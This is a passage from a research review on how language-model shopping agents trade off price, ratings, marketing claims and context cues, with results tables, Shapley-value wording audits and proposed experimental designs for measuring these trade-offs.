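| GPT-4.1 Mini | 65.6 | (6.4) | (−6.4) | 23.9 | 44.4 | 41.5 |
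| GPT-4.1 Nano | (2.9) | (−0.9) | (1.3) | (0.5) | (−2.0) | (0.0) |
| GPT-4o | 33.8 | 31.9 | 53.1 | 30.7 | 34.4 | 62.1 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 20.6 | 34.3 | 51.9 | (−4.0) | (1.9) | 11.8 |
| GPT-5 | 61.8 | 24.5 | 75.5 | 13.4 | 21.7 | 53.3 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 73.8 | 16.2 | 50.1 | 8.8 | 18.7 | 25.2 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 36.6 | 28.2 | 50.2 | (3.7) | 7.0 | 11.7 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 64.7 | 30.2 | 93.2 | (1.4) | (2.4) | 9.7 |
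| Llama 4 Scout | 50.6 | 16.5 | 59.5 | 8.1 | (6.2) | (8.7) |
| o3 | 77.6 | 15.2 | 83.3 | 7.7 | 18.7 | 48.4 |
| o4-mini | 81.2 | (12.4) | 55.5 | 8.5 | 20.7 | 38.5 |
| People | (5.0) | (9.4) | – | 9.9 | – | – |

Cherep and colleagues interpret these figures as a hierarchical rule, in which the models choose mainly by rating when the ratings differ and by price when they are equal. Llama 4 Maverick's preference for the cheaper product rose from 30 points to 93 when the ratings were equal, and o3's rose from 15 to 83. The price effect was larger in the equal-rating pairs for 15 of the 17 models.

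The two exceptions were Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 Mini. Claude's price effect fell from 33 points to a nonsignificant 20, and GPT-4.1 Mini showed no significant price effect in either set. With equal ratings, both were about 44 points more likely to choose a product with a claim. Both also favored the product they viewed second, Claude by 38 points and GPT-4.1 Mini by 19. So price wasn't always the next consideration when ratings were tied.

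Among the claims, "Wirecutter's top pick" had the largest effect in every set, followed by "Buy 1 Get 1 Free" and the best-seller claim. "Buy 1 Get 1 Free" made agents 51 points more likely to choose a video projector, although few buyers need a second one. In the main set, the offer's average effect was 37 points for durable goods, not far below the 42 points for consumables such as cookies and cheese.

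The human effects were much smaller, and only the effect of claims was significant. They are weak evidence of which rule people used. If some participants chose only by price and others only by rating, the average effects would be modest even though nobody made a trade-off.

### A steep weighted sum could look the same

A weighted sum can also produce the jump in price sensitivity. In the ACES experiment, which used a different task, a rating increase of 0.1 stars offset a price increase of 67% for GPT-4.1. Suppose a noise-free chooser applied that exchange rate in ABxLab, and take a rating of 100% to mean five stars. The largest price gap in the main pairs, 50%, would offset a rating lead of only 0.08 stars, or 1.6 points on the shop's scale. The chooser would therefore take the better-rated product in every pair whose ratings differed by at least two points, whatever the prices. When ratings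 were equal, it would always take the cheaper product, so its price effect would rise from zero to 100 points under the same weighted sum.

This calculation only illustrates the problem, because GPT-4.1 may weigh attributes differently in ABxLab, where its actual choices were less extreme. But it shows that price gaps capped at 50% are too small to distinguish a strict hierarchy from a high exchange rate.

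The comparison between the two sets has another weakness. The equal-rating pairs were different products from different categories, so the sets differed in more than the rating gap. In the original set, the researchers paired products that were next to each other in price order. In the equal-rating set, a product's partner could be up to ten places away. If this made the price gaps larger, the price effect could have grown for that reason alone. Making the ratings equal on the original pages would have avoided this problem.

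The claims provide better evidence, and for several models it goes against a strict order of rating, then price, then claims. Products with equal ratings almost always differed in price, so a chooser following that order would decide almost all of these pairs on price, without considering the claim. Yet a claim shifted choices in those pairs by 37 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 42 for GPT-4.1 and 44 for Claude Sonnet 4. Either these models weighed the claim against the price, or they ignored small price gaps, or they sometimes ranked the claim above price. GPT-4o, at least, does trade off price and claims in another task, the audit by Buecheler and colleagues, where a price premium of about 13% offset a best-seller claim.

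Llama 4 Maverick best fits the strict order of ratings, then price, then claims. When ratings were equal, it nearly always chose the cheaper product, and claims had almost no effect unless prices were equal too. GPT-4o Mini also ignored claims when prices differed, but in the main pairs it responded more to price than to ratings, so its choices don't suggest a rule that puts ratings first.

#### Larger gaps and three products

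Cherep and colleagues also tested whether larger differences in price or rating had larger effects on a smaller group of models. They selected new pairs from the catalog, some with similar ratings and a wide range of price gaps, and others with similar prices and a wide range of rating gaps. Even a twofold price difference had only a modest effect on the probability of choosing the cheaper product. A one-point rating difference rarely produced a significant preference, except in Claude Sonnet 4. The researchers conclude that agents respond much more to which product is cheaper or better rated than to the size of the difference.

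That would fit a one-attribute rule, but there are two other explanations. A model that already takes the cheaper product in 95% of trials at a 10% gap can take it at most 5 percentage points more often at a 100% gap, and a steep logit curve flattens in the same way. The prices also came from the catalog, so products that cost twice as much were probably better in ways the ratings didn't record. Neither set of pairs tests a trade-off, because the researchers varied one attribute while holding the other roughly constant. They never set a small rating advantage against a very large price difference.

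A smaller experiment with 20 sets of three products and six models found even stronger rating effects, from 74 points for Claude Sonnet 4 to 98 for o3. Being the cheapest of the three still added 42 to 57 points. It added 42 points even for o3, whose choices otherwise depended almost entirely on ratings. A model that always chose the highest-rated product and used price only to break ties could show such a large price effect only if products often tied for the highest rating.

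#### User profiles as switches

The priorities stated in the eight user profiles largely overrode everything else. Four profiles lowered the importance of a single attribute or of price and ratings together, and four raised it. For example, the user either "doesn't trust recommendations from experts" or "highly values" them, and is either "willing to pay more for a better product" or on a tight budget.

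The agents followed the claim almost every time when the user valued expert recommendations, but its effect nearly disappeared, and occasionally reversed, when the user distrusted experts. Cherep and colleagues take this as further evidence that the agents follow simple rules whose order depends on the user's profile.

A weighted sum whose weights depend on the user would behave similarly to a one-attribute rule. "On a tight budget" may raise the weight on price so much that price decides every pair in the experiment, even if a larger quality difference could still outweigh the price difference. Most profiles also mention only one attribute, with no indication of how much it matters, so an agent that follows the request closely has little reason to make a trade-off.

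*Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026) reports that price alone predicted all of Gemini 3.1 Pro's choices when the model played a student who wanted the most budget-friendly option. The model was following an instruction to choose by price, so the result doesn't show which rule it uses by default.

Profiles that differ by degree would make a better test. For example, three profiles could say that the user is willing to pay up to $5, $20 or $50 more for a clearly better product. If the price difference at which the agent starts choosing the cheaper product rises with the stated amount, the agent is adjusting a trade-off. If all three profiles produce the same choices, the switch interpretation is more convincing.

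### Evidence from other tasks

Some models appear to follow a one-attribute rule. *Can LLMs Capture Human Preferences?* (Goli and Singh, 2023) studied choices between rewards that arrive at different times and found that GPT-3.5 had a lexicographic preference for the earlier one. GPT-4 did not, though it was still less patient than people. A rule found in one model may therefore not hold for its successor.

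*PriceBench*, whose results date from 2026, used hotel bookings with a wider range of prices than ABxLab, from $45 to $1,650 a night. In one task, a three-star hotel with a review score of 8.0 out of 10 cost $148, and a four-star hotel with a score of 8.2 cost $281. Several models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4.1 Mini, took the cheaper room. A model that chose strictly by review score or by hotel stars would have taken the more expensive room.

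GPT-5.4 didn't choose by price alone. Its bookings as a whole imply that it would pay an estimated $107 more for an extra review point on a $250 room. GPT-4.1 Mini ignored price in ABxLab's web shop but was among the eight most price-sensitive models in *PriceBench*, so its apparent rule in the shop doesn't carry over to hotels.

Price didn't affect the choices of Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma3 4B until it reached about $200, so they behaved more as if they had a cutoff. A threshold alone doesn't make a rule noncompensatory, since a weighted sum can include a curved price term. To tell which kind of rule these models use, a researcher would have to offer them a much better room above $200 and see whether they ever choose it.

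The clearest evidence of trade-offs comes from the investment choices that Buchanan and Foster gave to twelve models in June 2026. They paired one investment, with an expected return of 10% and a standard deviation of 30% (the measure of risk), against others across a grid of returns and risks. For each of six models, they drew the line separating the investments the model preferred to this one from those it rejected. The line would be flat at a 10% return if a model put return first, and vertical at a 30% standard deviation if it put risk first.

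All six lines sloped upward instead, so the models accepted more risk in exchange for a higher return. The published estimates imply that offsetting a rise in risk from 30% to 35% would take about 3 percentage points of extra return for Gemma 2 9B and about 1 for Qwen3 14B.

Buchanan and Foster also report perfect scores for all twelve models on a continuity test, but these scores don't rule out a lexicographic rule. The test starts with an investment that the model ranks below a reference and improves it step by step into one that the model ranks above the reference. The model passes if its preference switches along the way. A model using a lexicographic rule would also switch, but abruptly.

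#### Fitting simple rules to model choices

Few studies have fitted the simple rules directly to the choices of language models. Jagadish and colleagues fitted take-the-best and tallying to the choices of Centaur, the model trained to imitate people, in 50 simulated experiments. Both rules predicted its choices much worse than the two theories their system ended up with, one of which was the take-the-best hybrid described in the first section.

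In the other theory, each difference between the two products counts as its ratio to the largest difference, raised to a power. Suppose four attributes are equally important, and the first product leads by 4 points on one attribute while the second leads by 2 points on each of the remaining three. A weighted sum favors the second product by 6 to 4. With a power of 2, the large lead counts as 1 and each smaller lead as (2/4)² = 0.25, so the first product wins by 1 to 0.75. Such a chooser seems to follow one attribute when one gap is much larger than the others, but adds up the attributes when the gaps are similar, so a researcher has to test both kinds of pair to see the full pattern.

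*Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) found that tallying, or choosing the option that wins on more attributes, matched 62% to 64% of general-purpose models' choices in two tasks, while a fitted statistical model matched 78% to 83%. This is evidence against tallying, but it doesn't test a lexicographic rule.

Hosseini, Khanna and Wang (2026), in *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models*, found lexicographic behavior in GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the open-weight OSS-120B. They gave the models a person's ranking of single items and asked which of two bundles the person would prefer. In the cases of interest, the ranking didn't determine the answer. For example, one bundle might contain the person's favorite item and the other several lower-ranked items.

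All four models nearly always chose the bundle with the highest-ranked item, even when it contained one item and the other contained 20. They rarely mentioned that they were making an assumption. A ranking doesn't show how much better one item is than the next, so the models had no amounts to weigh. The result therefore doesn't show that they would ignore a large price difference. The result may still apply to an agent whose user says only that battery life matters most and price comes second. The agent might treat that order as strict, even though the user would gladly give up an hour of battery life to save $50.

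### Trials that would decide

No one appears to have tested whether lexicographic and elimination rules fit a shopping agent's choices better than a steep weighted sum, for either the 2025 models or their successors. ABxLab could supply the data, since its software can rewrite both prices and ratings. A suitable experiment would use ten pairs of similar products, rating leads of 1, 2, 5 and 10 points, and price premiums of 0, 10, 25, 50, 100, 200 and 400% on the better-rated product. Running every combination with each product as the better-rated one, and in both viewing orders, would take 1,120 trials per model, or roughly 34 million tokens at about 30,000 tokens per trial.

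The rules make different predictions for this grid. A weighted sum with GPT-4.1's exchange rate from ACES would switch to the cheaper product at premiums of about 29% for a 1-point lead, 67% for a 2-point lead and 262% for a 5-point lead. For a 10-point lead, it would not switch at any premium in the range. A strict rating-first rule would never switch. A semiorder with a threshold of 3 points would choose the cheaper product at every premium above zero for leads of 1 or 2 points, and the better-rated product at every premium for leads of 5 or 10 points.

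Swapping which product has the higher rating balances out unrecorded differences between the products. If an agent prefers one brand regardless of its rating, that preference will favor the better-rated product in half the trials and count against it in the other half. The premiums should also be created by changing the prices of the same products, as in the price series that Sun and colleagues used, so that a higher price doesn't come with better features.

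Further trials could give the lower-rated product three small advantages, such as a slightly longer battery life, a longer warranty and faster delivery, first one at a time and then together. If no single advantage changes the choice but all three together do, the agent is adding them up. A lexicographic chooser that puts rating first would ignore all three.

The analysis should fit each rule to some of the product pairs and test it on the others, with the same allowance for noise and lapses. The weighted sum must allow very uneven weights, because restricting it to equal or moderate weights would favor take-the-best. For some models, a weighted sum with very uneven weights and a rating-first rule may still predict equally well. In that case, the researcher can report the highest price premium at which the model kept choosing the better-rated product, as a lower bound on what the model would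 pay for that rating lead.

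## Testing whether wording and context change the weights

An exchange rate, or even a lower bound on one, may hold only for the wording used to measure it. Requests also often include context cues, which describe the occasion but leave the options unchanged, such as "I just finished a big project and want to treat myself." A cue like this can change a model's choices in more than one way, and anyone predicting what an agent will buy needs to know which way.

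### Level shifts and weight changes

Suppose an agent chooses between standard headphones and a premium pair. After a practical request, the log-odds of choosing the premium pair are 2 minus 0.05 for every dollar of extra price, so the agent picks each pair half the time when the premium pair is $40 more expensive. If the user mentions a treat, that might cause a level shift, such as adding 1 to the log-odds at every price, or a weight change, such as halving the weight on price to 0.025 per dollar. The table shows how often the agent would choose the premium pair.

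| Extra price of the premium pair | Practical request | Treat, level shift | Treat, weight change |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 88% | 95% | 88% |
| $40 | 50% | 73% | 73% |
| $80 | 12% | 27% | 50% |
| $120 | 2% | 5% | 27% |

A researcher who tested only the $40 gap would see a rise from 50% to 73% in both cases, but at $80 and $120 the two curves are far apart. The two cases also imply different exchange rates between stars and dollars. If a star of customer rating adds 4 to the log-odds, the agent will pay $80 per star after a practical request. A level shift keeps that rate and adds a flat $20 to what the agent will pay for the premium pair, however much better it is. The weight change doubles the rate to $160 per star.

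To tell the two apart, a researcher varies the price gap under both requests and adds an interaction term to the statistical model:

log-odds of premium = a + b × T + c × G + d × (T × G)

Here G is the price gap, and T is 1 if the user mentions a treat and 0 otherwise. The effect of an extra dollar is c after a practical request and c + d after a request that mentions a treat, so d measures the change in price sensitivity. In the example, the level shift has b = 1 and d = 0, while the weight change has b = 0 and d = 0.025.

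The comparison has to use log-odds because percentages can make a shift in level look like a change in price sensitivity. As the price gap grows from $0 to $80, the share of premium choices falls by 76 points after a practical request and by 68 points after a level shift. The two curves have the same slope in log-odds, so the agent is equally sensitive to price in both cases. The drop is smaller after the level shift because the shift moves part of the curve into the range where percentages flatten out.

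A cue can also change how noisy the choices are, which scales the coefficients on price and quality by the same factor. The researcher therefore has to vary quality as well as price.

### Cues for pleasure and practical purchases

In September 2026, Sun and colleagues published the largest experiment to separate level shifts from weight changes in shopping. It tests a theory of human choice from *A Cognitive Theory of Reasoning and Choice* (Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues, 2026). Andrei Shleifer co-wrote both papers.

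According to the theory, a person first decides what kind of problem they face by matching it to similar problems from their past. A plain jar of jam in a supermarket aisle reminds a shopper of buying staples, which draws attention to price. The same jam in a fancy jar on a wooden tasting board reminds them of the pleasure of eating it, which draws attention to quality. Attention acts as a weight. If a shopper's attention to price is 0.5, a $6 difference between two jams affects the choice as much as a $3 difference would with full attention. A context that suggests pleasure should therefore reduce the weight people put on price relative to quality.

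#### The design

Sun and colleagues used 800 questions about 100 products, each offering a standard version and a premium one. Each question appeared both without a cue and with five pairs of cues, which Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote to fit the product.

| Cue | Pleasure version | Practical version |
|---|---|---|
| Reason for shopping | Curious about the category and considering an upgrade | Replacing a worn-out item without overpaying |
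| Store page | Specialty shop with staff notes on quality | Marketplace page sorted by price |
| Payment | Gift card | Checking account |
| Justification | A treat after a demanding project | An ordinary purchase |
| Focus | What the product will be like to use | How to complete the purchase and compare trade-offs |

These 11 conditions produced 8,800 baseline questions. The ten price steps, which multiplied the premium price by factors from 1 to 2, added 88,000. Five levels of described quality added another 44,000, for a total of about 140,000.

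For every model, the researchers then estimated an equation like the one above, replacing the dollar gap with the logarithm of either the price factor or the quality ratio. The theory predicts a positive interaction in both equations, because pleasure cues should weaken the negative effect of price and strengthen the positive effect of quality.

#### Choices changed, but the weights mostly did not follow the theory

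All 12 models chose the premium product more often after pleasure cues than after practical ones, and the average model chose it more than twice as often. The treat cue had the largest effect, with a premium share 248% higher than after the ordinary-purchase cue. The gift card cue had the smallest effect, at 36%. With no cue, the models' choices were much closer to their choices after pleasure cues than after practical ones, so most of the difference came from practical cues weakening a default preference for premium products.

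The sensitivity analysis covered ten models and five cues, or 50 combinations. In 13 of them (26%), the model became less sensitive to price and more sensitive to quality, as the theory predicted. In 6 (12%), it did the opposite, and in the remaining 31 (62%), both sensitivities rose or both fell. If each sensitivity had been equally likely to rise or fall, independently of the other, about 25% of the combinations would have matched the theory.

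The cues affected different models differently. The store-page cue worked as predicted in six of the ten models, but the reason for shopping didn't work as predicted in any of them. Noise is an unlikely explanation, because the estimates were precise and the pattern was similar when the researchers measured price and quality as differences instead of ratios.

The 26% figure may understate how often the exchange rate moved in the predicted direction, because Sun and colleagues counted the direction in which each sensitivity moved, not the change in their ratio. When both sensitivities rise, the ratio of quality to price also rises if sensitivity to quality grows by a larger proportion. Still, a large majority of combinations failed the stricter test, even though the effect on choices had the predicted sign in nearly all of them. A researcher who measured only how often models chose the premium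 product would have concluded that they respond to context as people do.

The study has no sensitivity results for GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, its two leading commercial models, because it lacked their logits. Fitting a conditional logit model to their choices at different prices could provide these results.

#### Earlier purchases in the same prompt

Earlier shopping can also affect a model's choice. Sun and colleagues put eight example problems about other products before a question with no cue. The examples contained cues but no answers, so the models had no choices to copy. Seven open-weight models from the Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 families chose the premium product 49% of the time on average when all eight examples had practical cues, and 74% when all eight had pleasure cues. An agent that has just helped someone buy several gifts may pick a more expensive dish soap for the same person.

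Cues mattered most when the choice was otherwise uncertain. They had less effect on clearly practical products, such as measuring tape, and clearly pleasurable ones, such as watercolor paints, than on those in between. Part of that pattern could arise because the same change in log-odds moves a percentage less near 0% or 100%. But the effect was also smaller in log-odds for questions that a model had answered confidently without a cue, which the percentage scale can't explain. The size of the level shift therefore seems to depend on the question.

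#### Larger models and reasoning

Larger models and models that reason before answering were not reliably less sensitive to context. They should have been if language models had a limit similar to the limited attention that Bordalo and colleagues say partly explains people's sensitivity. The two largest Qwen 3 models responded less to cues than the two smaller ones, but Gemma 3 27B responded about three times as strongly as Gemma 3 4B. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash responded more than Qwen 3 32B. Turning on reasoning did not reduce the effect in any of the four Qwen 3 models and increased it in two.

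Reasoning brought the sensitivities closer to the theory's predictions for the focus cue, which is almost an instruction to consider a particular attribute. With reasoning, both sensitivities changed as predicted in all four Qwen models, which had not happened without it. The results for the other cues were inconsistent.

Studies of older models also found that models did not simply become more rational. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, gave classic psychology questions to models available in 2023 and 2024. Of six questions about preferences, Claude 3 Opus answered four as most people do, the smaller Claude 3 Haiku answered three that way, and the older Claude 2 answered one. The questions compare answers rather than sensitivities, so a model could pass them and still fail Sun and colleagues' test.

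#### The missing human experiment

Sun and colleagues took their human benchmark from the theory and from earlier studies with different tasks, rather than giving people the same questions. Some of those earlier studies point to complications.

The treat cue, for example, draws on *Justification Effects on Consumer Choice of Hedonic and Utilitarian Goods* (Okada, 2005), which argues that people want to spend on pleasure but need a reason to. Participants rated a pleasurable product above a practical one when they saw each alone, but tended to choose the practical one when they saw both together. They were also willing to spend more time to get pleasurable goods and more money to get practical ones. Okada compared different goods, such as a DVD player and a food processor, while Sun and colleagues compared a better and a worse version of the same product, so it is uncertain how much a treat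 cue would change people's price sensitivity in these questions, or whether 26% is low by human standards. Individual people might also respond inconsistently across five cues.

### Dividing a choice between attributes and wording

Context cues are deliberate changes to a prompt, but a prompt also contains labels, punctuation and instructions that the researcher may have chosen without much thought. *Token Noise and the Illusion of Preference* (Mohammadi, 2024) proposes a way to measure how much these details matter. The results below come from the November 2026 version, which tests Qwen 3.8 27B, Muse Glimmer, Gemma 4 31B and Gemma 4 12B.

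In the main example, flight A costs $200 and takes five hours, and flight B costs $350 and takes two. Muse Glimmer gave A a probability of 0.438. After Mohammadi added four invisible characters to the question, the probability rose to 0.531, which reversed the model's choice. Adding five blank lines lowered Gemma 4 12B's probability of choosing A from 0.915 to 0.593. Sampling the original prompt many times would not reveal these shifts because the text stays the same each time.

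#### A worked example with two edits

Changing one detail at a time shows that the answer moves, but when several details change together, their effects may depend on each other. Mohammadi divides the total with the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing a jointly produced result among its contributors. Each edit gets the change it causes when added to the prompt, averaged over every order in which the edits could be made. In symbols, if v(S) is the change in log-odds caused by a set of edits S, then

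Shapley value of edit i = average over all orders of [v(edits before i, plus i) − v(edits before i)]

With two edits there are only two orders. Take a rise in flight A's price from $200 to $350 as one edit. For the other, combine ten small changes of wording and format, such as "Option" for "Flight" and a semicolon for a comma. Mohammadi's published figures for Muse Glimmer imply these results:

| Prompt | Log-odds of choosing A | Probability of A |
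|---|---|---|
| Original | −0.25 | 44% |
| New wording | 0.25 | 56% |
| Higher price | −3.50 | 3% |
| New wording and higher price | −2.25 | 10% |

Changing the price lowers the log-odds by 3.25 if it comes before the wording change and by 2.50 if it comes after, so its Shapley value is the average, −2.875. Changing the wording raises the log-odds by 0.50 if it comes first and by 1.25 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is 0.875. The two values add up to −2.00, the total change from the original prompt to the one with both edits. The price change accounts for 77% of the sum of their absolute values, and the wording change for 23%.

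The same four prompts show both effects described at the start of this section. At the original price, the new wording shifts the level by 0.50. It also makes the price increase matter 23% less, which is an interaction between wording and price. A study that used only one wording would have reported the price sensitivity under that wording as the model's price sensitivity in general.

Mohammadi treated the ten changes as separate edits. Adding the price change makes 11 edits, which can be combined into 2,048 possible prompts. For Qwen 3.8 27B and Muse Glimmer, the wording edits together received more credit than the $150 price change in half of the 16 flight questions. For the two Gemma models, the price change received more credit than the wording edits in three quarters of the questions.

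A Shapley value averages an edit's effect over every order in which the edits can be made, so it can hide effects that cancel out. Putting both flights on one line raised Muse Glimmer's log-odds of choosing A by 0.38 when it was the only edit and lowered them by 0.38 when it was made after all the others, but the edit's Shapley value was only −0.08. Mohammadi therefore reports the effect of making each edit alone and of removing it from the full set.

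#### What share the attributes get

A second version of the audit divides credit for the answer among the words of one prompt. It replaces each word with an underscore, then restores the words in 1,000 random orders. The attribute share is the credit for the prices and travel times, regardless of direction, divided by the credit for the whole prompt.

For Muse Glimmer's answer to the main flight question, the two prices and two travel times received 11.2% of the credit. The "B" in the instruction to answer A or B received more than any other word. Across the 16 flight questions, the median share of credit given to the attributes ranged from 8.6% for Muse Glimmer to 37.7% for Gemma 4 31B. The median share was also below half in every hotel and smartphone question.

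These figures don't mean that price and travel time decide only 11% of Muse Glimmer's choices. The flight prompt has 49 pieces, so the four attribute values would together get 8.2% if every piece got equal credit. Most of the prompts in the average also have many words replaced by underscores, and "$200" means little without the words around it. Removing any one attribute value from the complete prompt moved the log-odds by 1.5 to 2.3. When one flight was better on one attribute and no worse on the other, every model gave it a probability above 0.9.

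The share also depends on how the researcher divides the prompt. For Qwen 3.8 27B, the median share was 19% when every word was separate, 41% when each value was grouped with the words around it, and 65% when all the other words formed one group. Changing the placeholder or the scale made much less difference. The edit version is more useful for measuring trade-offs because each of its prompts is a complete question that someone might ask.

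### Framing effects under other wordings

Mohammadi also tested the word "only." Writing that flight A "costs only $200" raised Muse Glimmer's probability of choosing it from 0.438 to 0.531. Mohammadi then added the word to all 1,024 combinations of the ten wording edits. It raised the probability of A in 347 of them, lowered it in 429 and had no effect in 248. For example, it had no effect when the only other change to the original was replacing "costs" with "is priced at." In both Gemma models, "only" lowered the probability of A in nearly every combination.

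A researcher using a reasonable prompt could therefore have reported an effect in either direction. Small effects are the most likely to reverse, and this one was about 0.37 in log-odds at the original wording, less than the 0.50 shift from the ten harmless edits combined.

Other framing effects are more stable. *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (2026) tested seven models on high-stakes decisions in which the same probabilities appeared as gains or losses. The average difference in risk-taking was 0.363 with both fixed templates and conversational paraphrases. Giving models more facts may not remove a framing effect. In *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (2026), models could open up to four cards of extra information before choosing between a safe option and a gamble, but two models still chose the safe option 28 to 66 points more often under one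 wording than the other. Neither paper tested shopping decisions, but Buecheler and colleagues, who measured the effect of gain/loss wording in money, also found a large effect on GPT-4o.

### When context is information about the user

A change in choices is a mistake when the new wording adds no information about what the user wants. Invisible characters add none, and neither does "only" before a price that the model can already see, so neither should change the model's choice. But someone who asks for a replacement "without overpaying" has expressed a preference about price, and an agent that picks a cheaper product is following the request.

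Some of Sun and colleagues' cues fall into this category. They describe the cues as never mentioning price or quality, but one practical cue for a chef's knife contains those words about overpaying, and another describes a page sorted by price. The payment cue is a better test because the shopper keeps any unspent money whether they use a gift card or a checking account. It also had the smallest effect. Even here, the agent may be predicting that people spend gift cards more freely, as earlier studies suggest they do. Whether it should act on that prediction depends on whether the user wants it to shop as they would or to treat every dollar alike.

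The gift-card cue is ambiguous in the same way as the grocery prices that Gui and Toubia studied. "I'm paying with a gift card" may mean that the user feels free to spend more, or it may only describe the payment method. No model can give the right answer to both kinds of user.

#### The right direction but the wrong size

A model can take a sensible inference too far. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* estimated willingness to pay from 240 choices between hotel rooms, with and without information about the guest. The table shows the early 2026 estimates for access to the hotel's club, in Hong Kong dollars.

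| Information about the guest | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-4o | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,874 | 1,349 | 849 |
| Student traveling as cheaply as possible | −190 | 160 | No estimate |
| Business traveler whose employer pays | 9,746 | 12,730 | 92,562 |

The changes are in the expected directions, because the student description asks for the cheapest possible trip, while in the business description the employer pays for everything and wants the guest to be as comfortable as possible. But rooms cost between HK$1,600 and HK$3,200, so no two rooms differed in price by more than HK$1,600. The business figures, such as HK$92,562 for breakfast and cocktails, therefore show that price had almost no influence on the choices, and shouldn't be read as amounts Gemini would pay. In the human study that supplied the room attributes, business travelers would pay HK$513 for club access and leisure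 travelers HK$411. Those travelers had not received such extreme instructions, so only the contrast in scale is informative.

Past choices also changed the estimates. After three examples in which the guest had taken the more expensive room, the value of club access rose by a factor of 6 to 10. Three choices are weak evidence for such a large change, especially because the rooms were paired at random and also differed in other features. One example in which the guest chose a clearly cheap room lowered every value for Llama and Gemini but raised most of GPT-4o's. GPT-4o's response looks like an error, since choosing a cheap room seems unlikely to be evidence that a guest wants to spend more.

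The effect of longer descriptions is harder to interpret. Cutting the explanation of what the club offers roughly halved its value for all three models, and adding praise for the harbor view nearly doubled the value of the view or raised it even more. But the shorter club description left out breakfast and evening cocktails, which a guest might reasonably pay for. A test of wording alone would have to use descriptions that contain the same facts.

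A description can change a model's choices even when it contains no information about the user's tastes. Without a persona, Gemma 4 12B chose the cheaper flight in Mohammadi's example with a probability of 0.915. Adding only "You are a consumer" lowered this to 0.562. The sentence received about 1% of the credit for the answer, but it raised the attribute share from 21% to 34%. It mainly changed how the model responded to the rest of the prompt, so a cue's credit isn't enough to show whether the cue changes the weights.

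A follow-up condition can help distinguish inference about the user from error. After the gift-card cue, the researcher could add "My budget and what I want are the same as usual." If the effect disappears, the model had probably inferred from the cue that the user's budget or preferences had changed. If the effect remains, the model is responding to the cue even though the user has ruled out that inference. The researcher should also add the sentence to the checking-account condition so that the prompts still differ only in the cue.

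### A procedure for testing a frame or cue

A good test uses several paraphrases of each frame and varies price and quality within each one. Comparing the paraphrases shows how much the weights vary when the meaning stays the same. Because price and quality also vary, researchers can tell whether the frame changes the weights or only raises or lowers the model's responses overall.

1. **Write the paraphrases before collecting any answers.** Five versions each of a pleasure request, a practical request and a neutral one would be a reasonable start. Someone else should check that none of them adds facts or hints about price. *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (2026) did this with instructions that ranged from prohibitive to permissive, adding a formal and a conversational version of each and checking that neither introduced rewards or penalties.

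2. **Cross them with the attributes.** With 20 pairs of products, seven price premiums, three rating leads and both orders, the 15 requests make 12,600 prompts. The premiums should extend far enough for the model to switch products under every request.

3. **Estimate separate weights for each paraphrase.** Suppose the price weights for paraphrases of the same frame have a standard deviation of 0.008. With five paraphrases per frame, the difference between two frames has a standard error of about 0.005. A change from 0.050 to 0.025 is then about five standard errors, while a change from 0.050 to 0.042 is less than two and could come from the choice of wording. Running more trials on the same five paraphrases would not remove this uncertainty.

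4. **Compare the frame with ordinary rewording.** *Silent Arbitration* (2026) did so for models that had received conflicting instructions of equal authority. On a scale where 0 means identical distributions of responses and 1 means no overlap, changing the frame moved responses by 0.24 to 0.34, depending on the model. Changing only the connecting phrase moved them by 0.02 to 0.08. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026), which compared models' preferences across deployment contexts, a change of context had a significant effect in 37% of tests and a paraphrase in 10%. Shopping studies need their own baseline, since Mohammadi's results show that rewording can matter as much as price.

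5. **Set the criteria in advance.** *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* required, for example, that incentives outweigh the frame by at least 1.15 times in a bargaining task under every paraphrase. All its criteria held. A shopping study could require the quality-to-price ratio to rise under at least four of five matched paraphrases, with an average increase of at least 20%.

The researcher should then report the level shift, the change in each weight and the resulting exchange rate for every paraphrase. If the rate varies as much between paraphrases as between frames, the researcher should report the whole range instead of a single figure. Changing the question format, such as from a choice to a rating, requires a separate test.

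## Testing whether different questions and option sets give the same preferences

Some shopping software asks a language model for the most a user would pay for a flight, or how much cheaper one flight would have to be to match another, and then calculates the best purchase from the answers instead of asking the model to choose. If the model gives each attribute a stable weight, every version of the question should lead to the same exchange rate between price and other attributes.

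In the earlier example, headphones A cost $60 and have 4.1 stars, while headphones B cost $80 and have 4.5 stars. If a star is worth $80 to the user, B's extra 0.4 stars are worth $32. A model asked to choose between the two should pick B as long as it costs less than $32 more than A. If asked how much the user would pay for each pair, the model should give an answer $32 higher for B. If asked how far B's price could rise before the user stopped preferring it, the model should answer $12, which would widen the price gap from $20 to $32.

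People often express different preferences when asked in different ways. In 1988, Tversky, Sattath and Slovic compared choice with matching, a task in which people fill in a missing value to make two options equally good. The more important attribute influenced choice more than matching, so the rate at which people traded one attribute for another depended on the question.

*Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* (O'Donoghue, Sprenger and colleagues, 2026) revisits a similar finding about gambles. Many people choose a bet with a high chance of a moderate prize over one with a low chance of a large prize, but put a higher price on the riskier bet. Noise alone could produce some of this mismatch. Suppose 60% of a group mildly prefer the safer bet. They choose it 90% of the time but price it higher only 55% of the time, because pricing is harder. The other 40% strongly prefer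 the riskier bet and favor the safer one only 10% of the time in either task. The group then picks the safer bet in 58% of choices but prices it higher in only 37% of cases, even though each person's preferences are the same in both tasks.

When O'Donoghue and colleagues allowed for such noise, they could statistically reject stable preferences in only about 20% of 323 earlier experiments, even under their strictest assumptions. A sharper test, using data that linked each person's choices to the same person's valuations, rejected stable preferences in roughly 80% of 84 groupings. However, the deviations had no consistent direction, and the result held only on the assumption that preferences and noise were normally distributed. So a good test collects both kinds of answer from the same chooser many times, which is difficult with people but easy with a language model.

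### Asking about money in two ways

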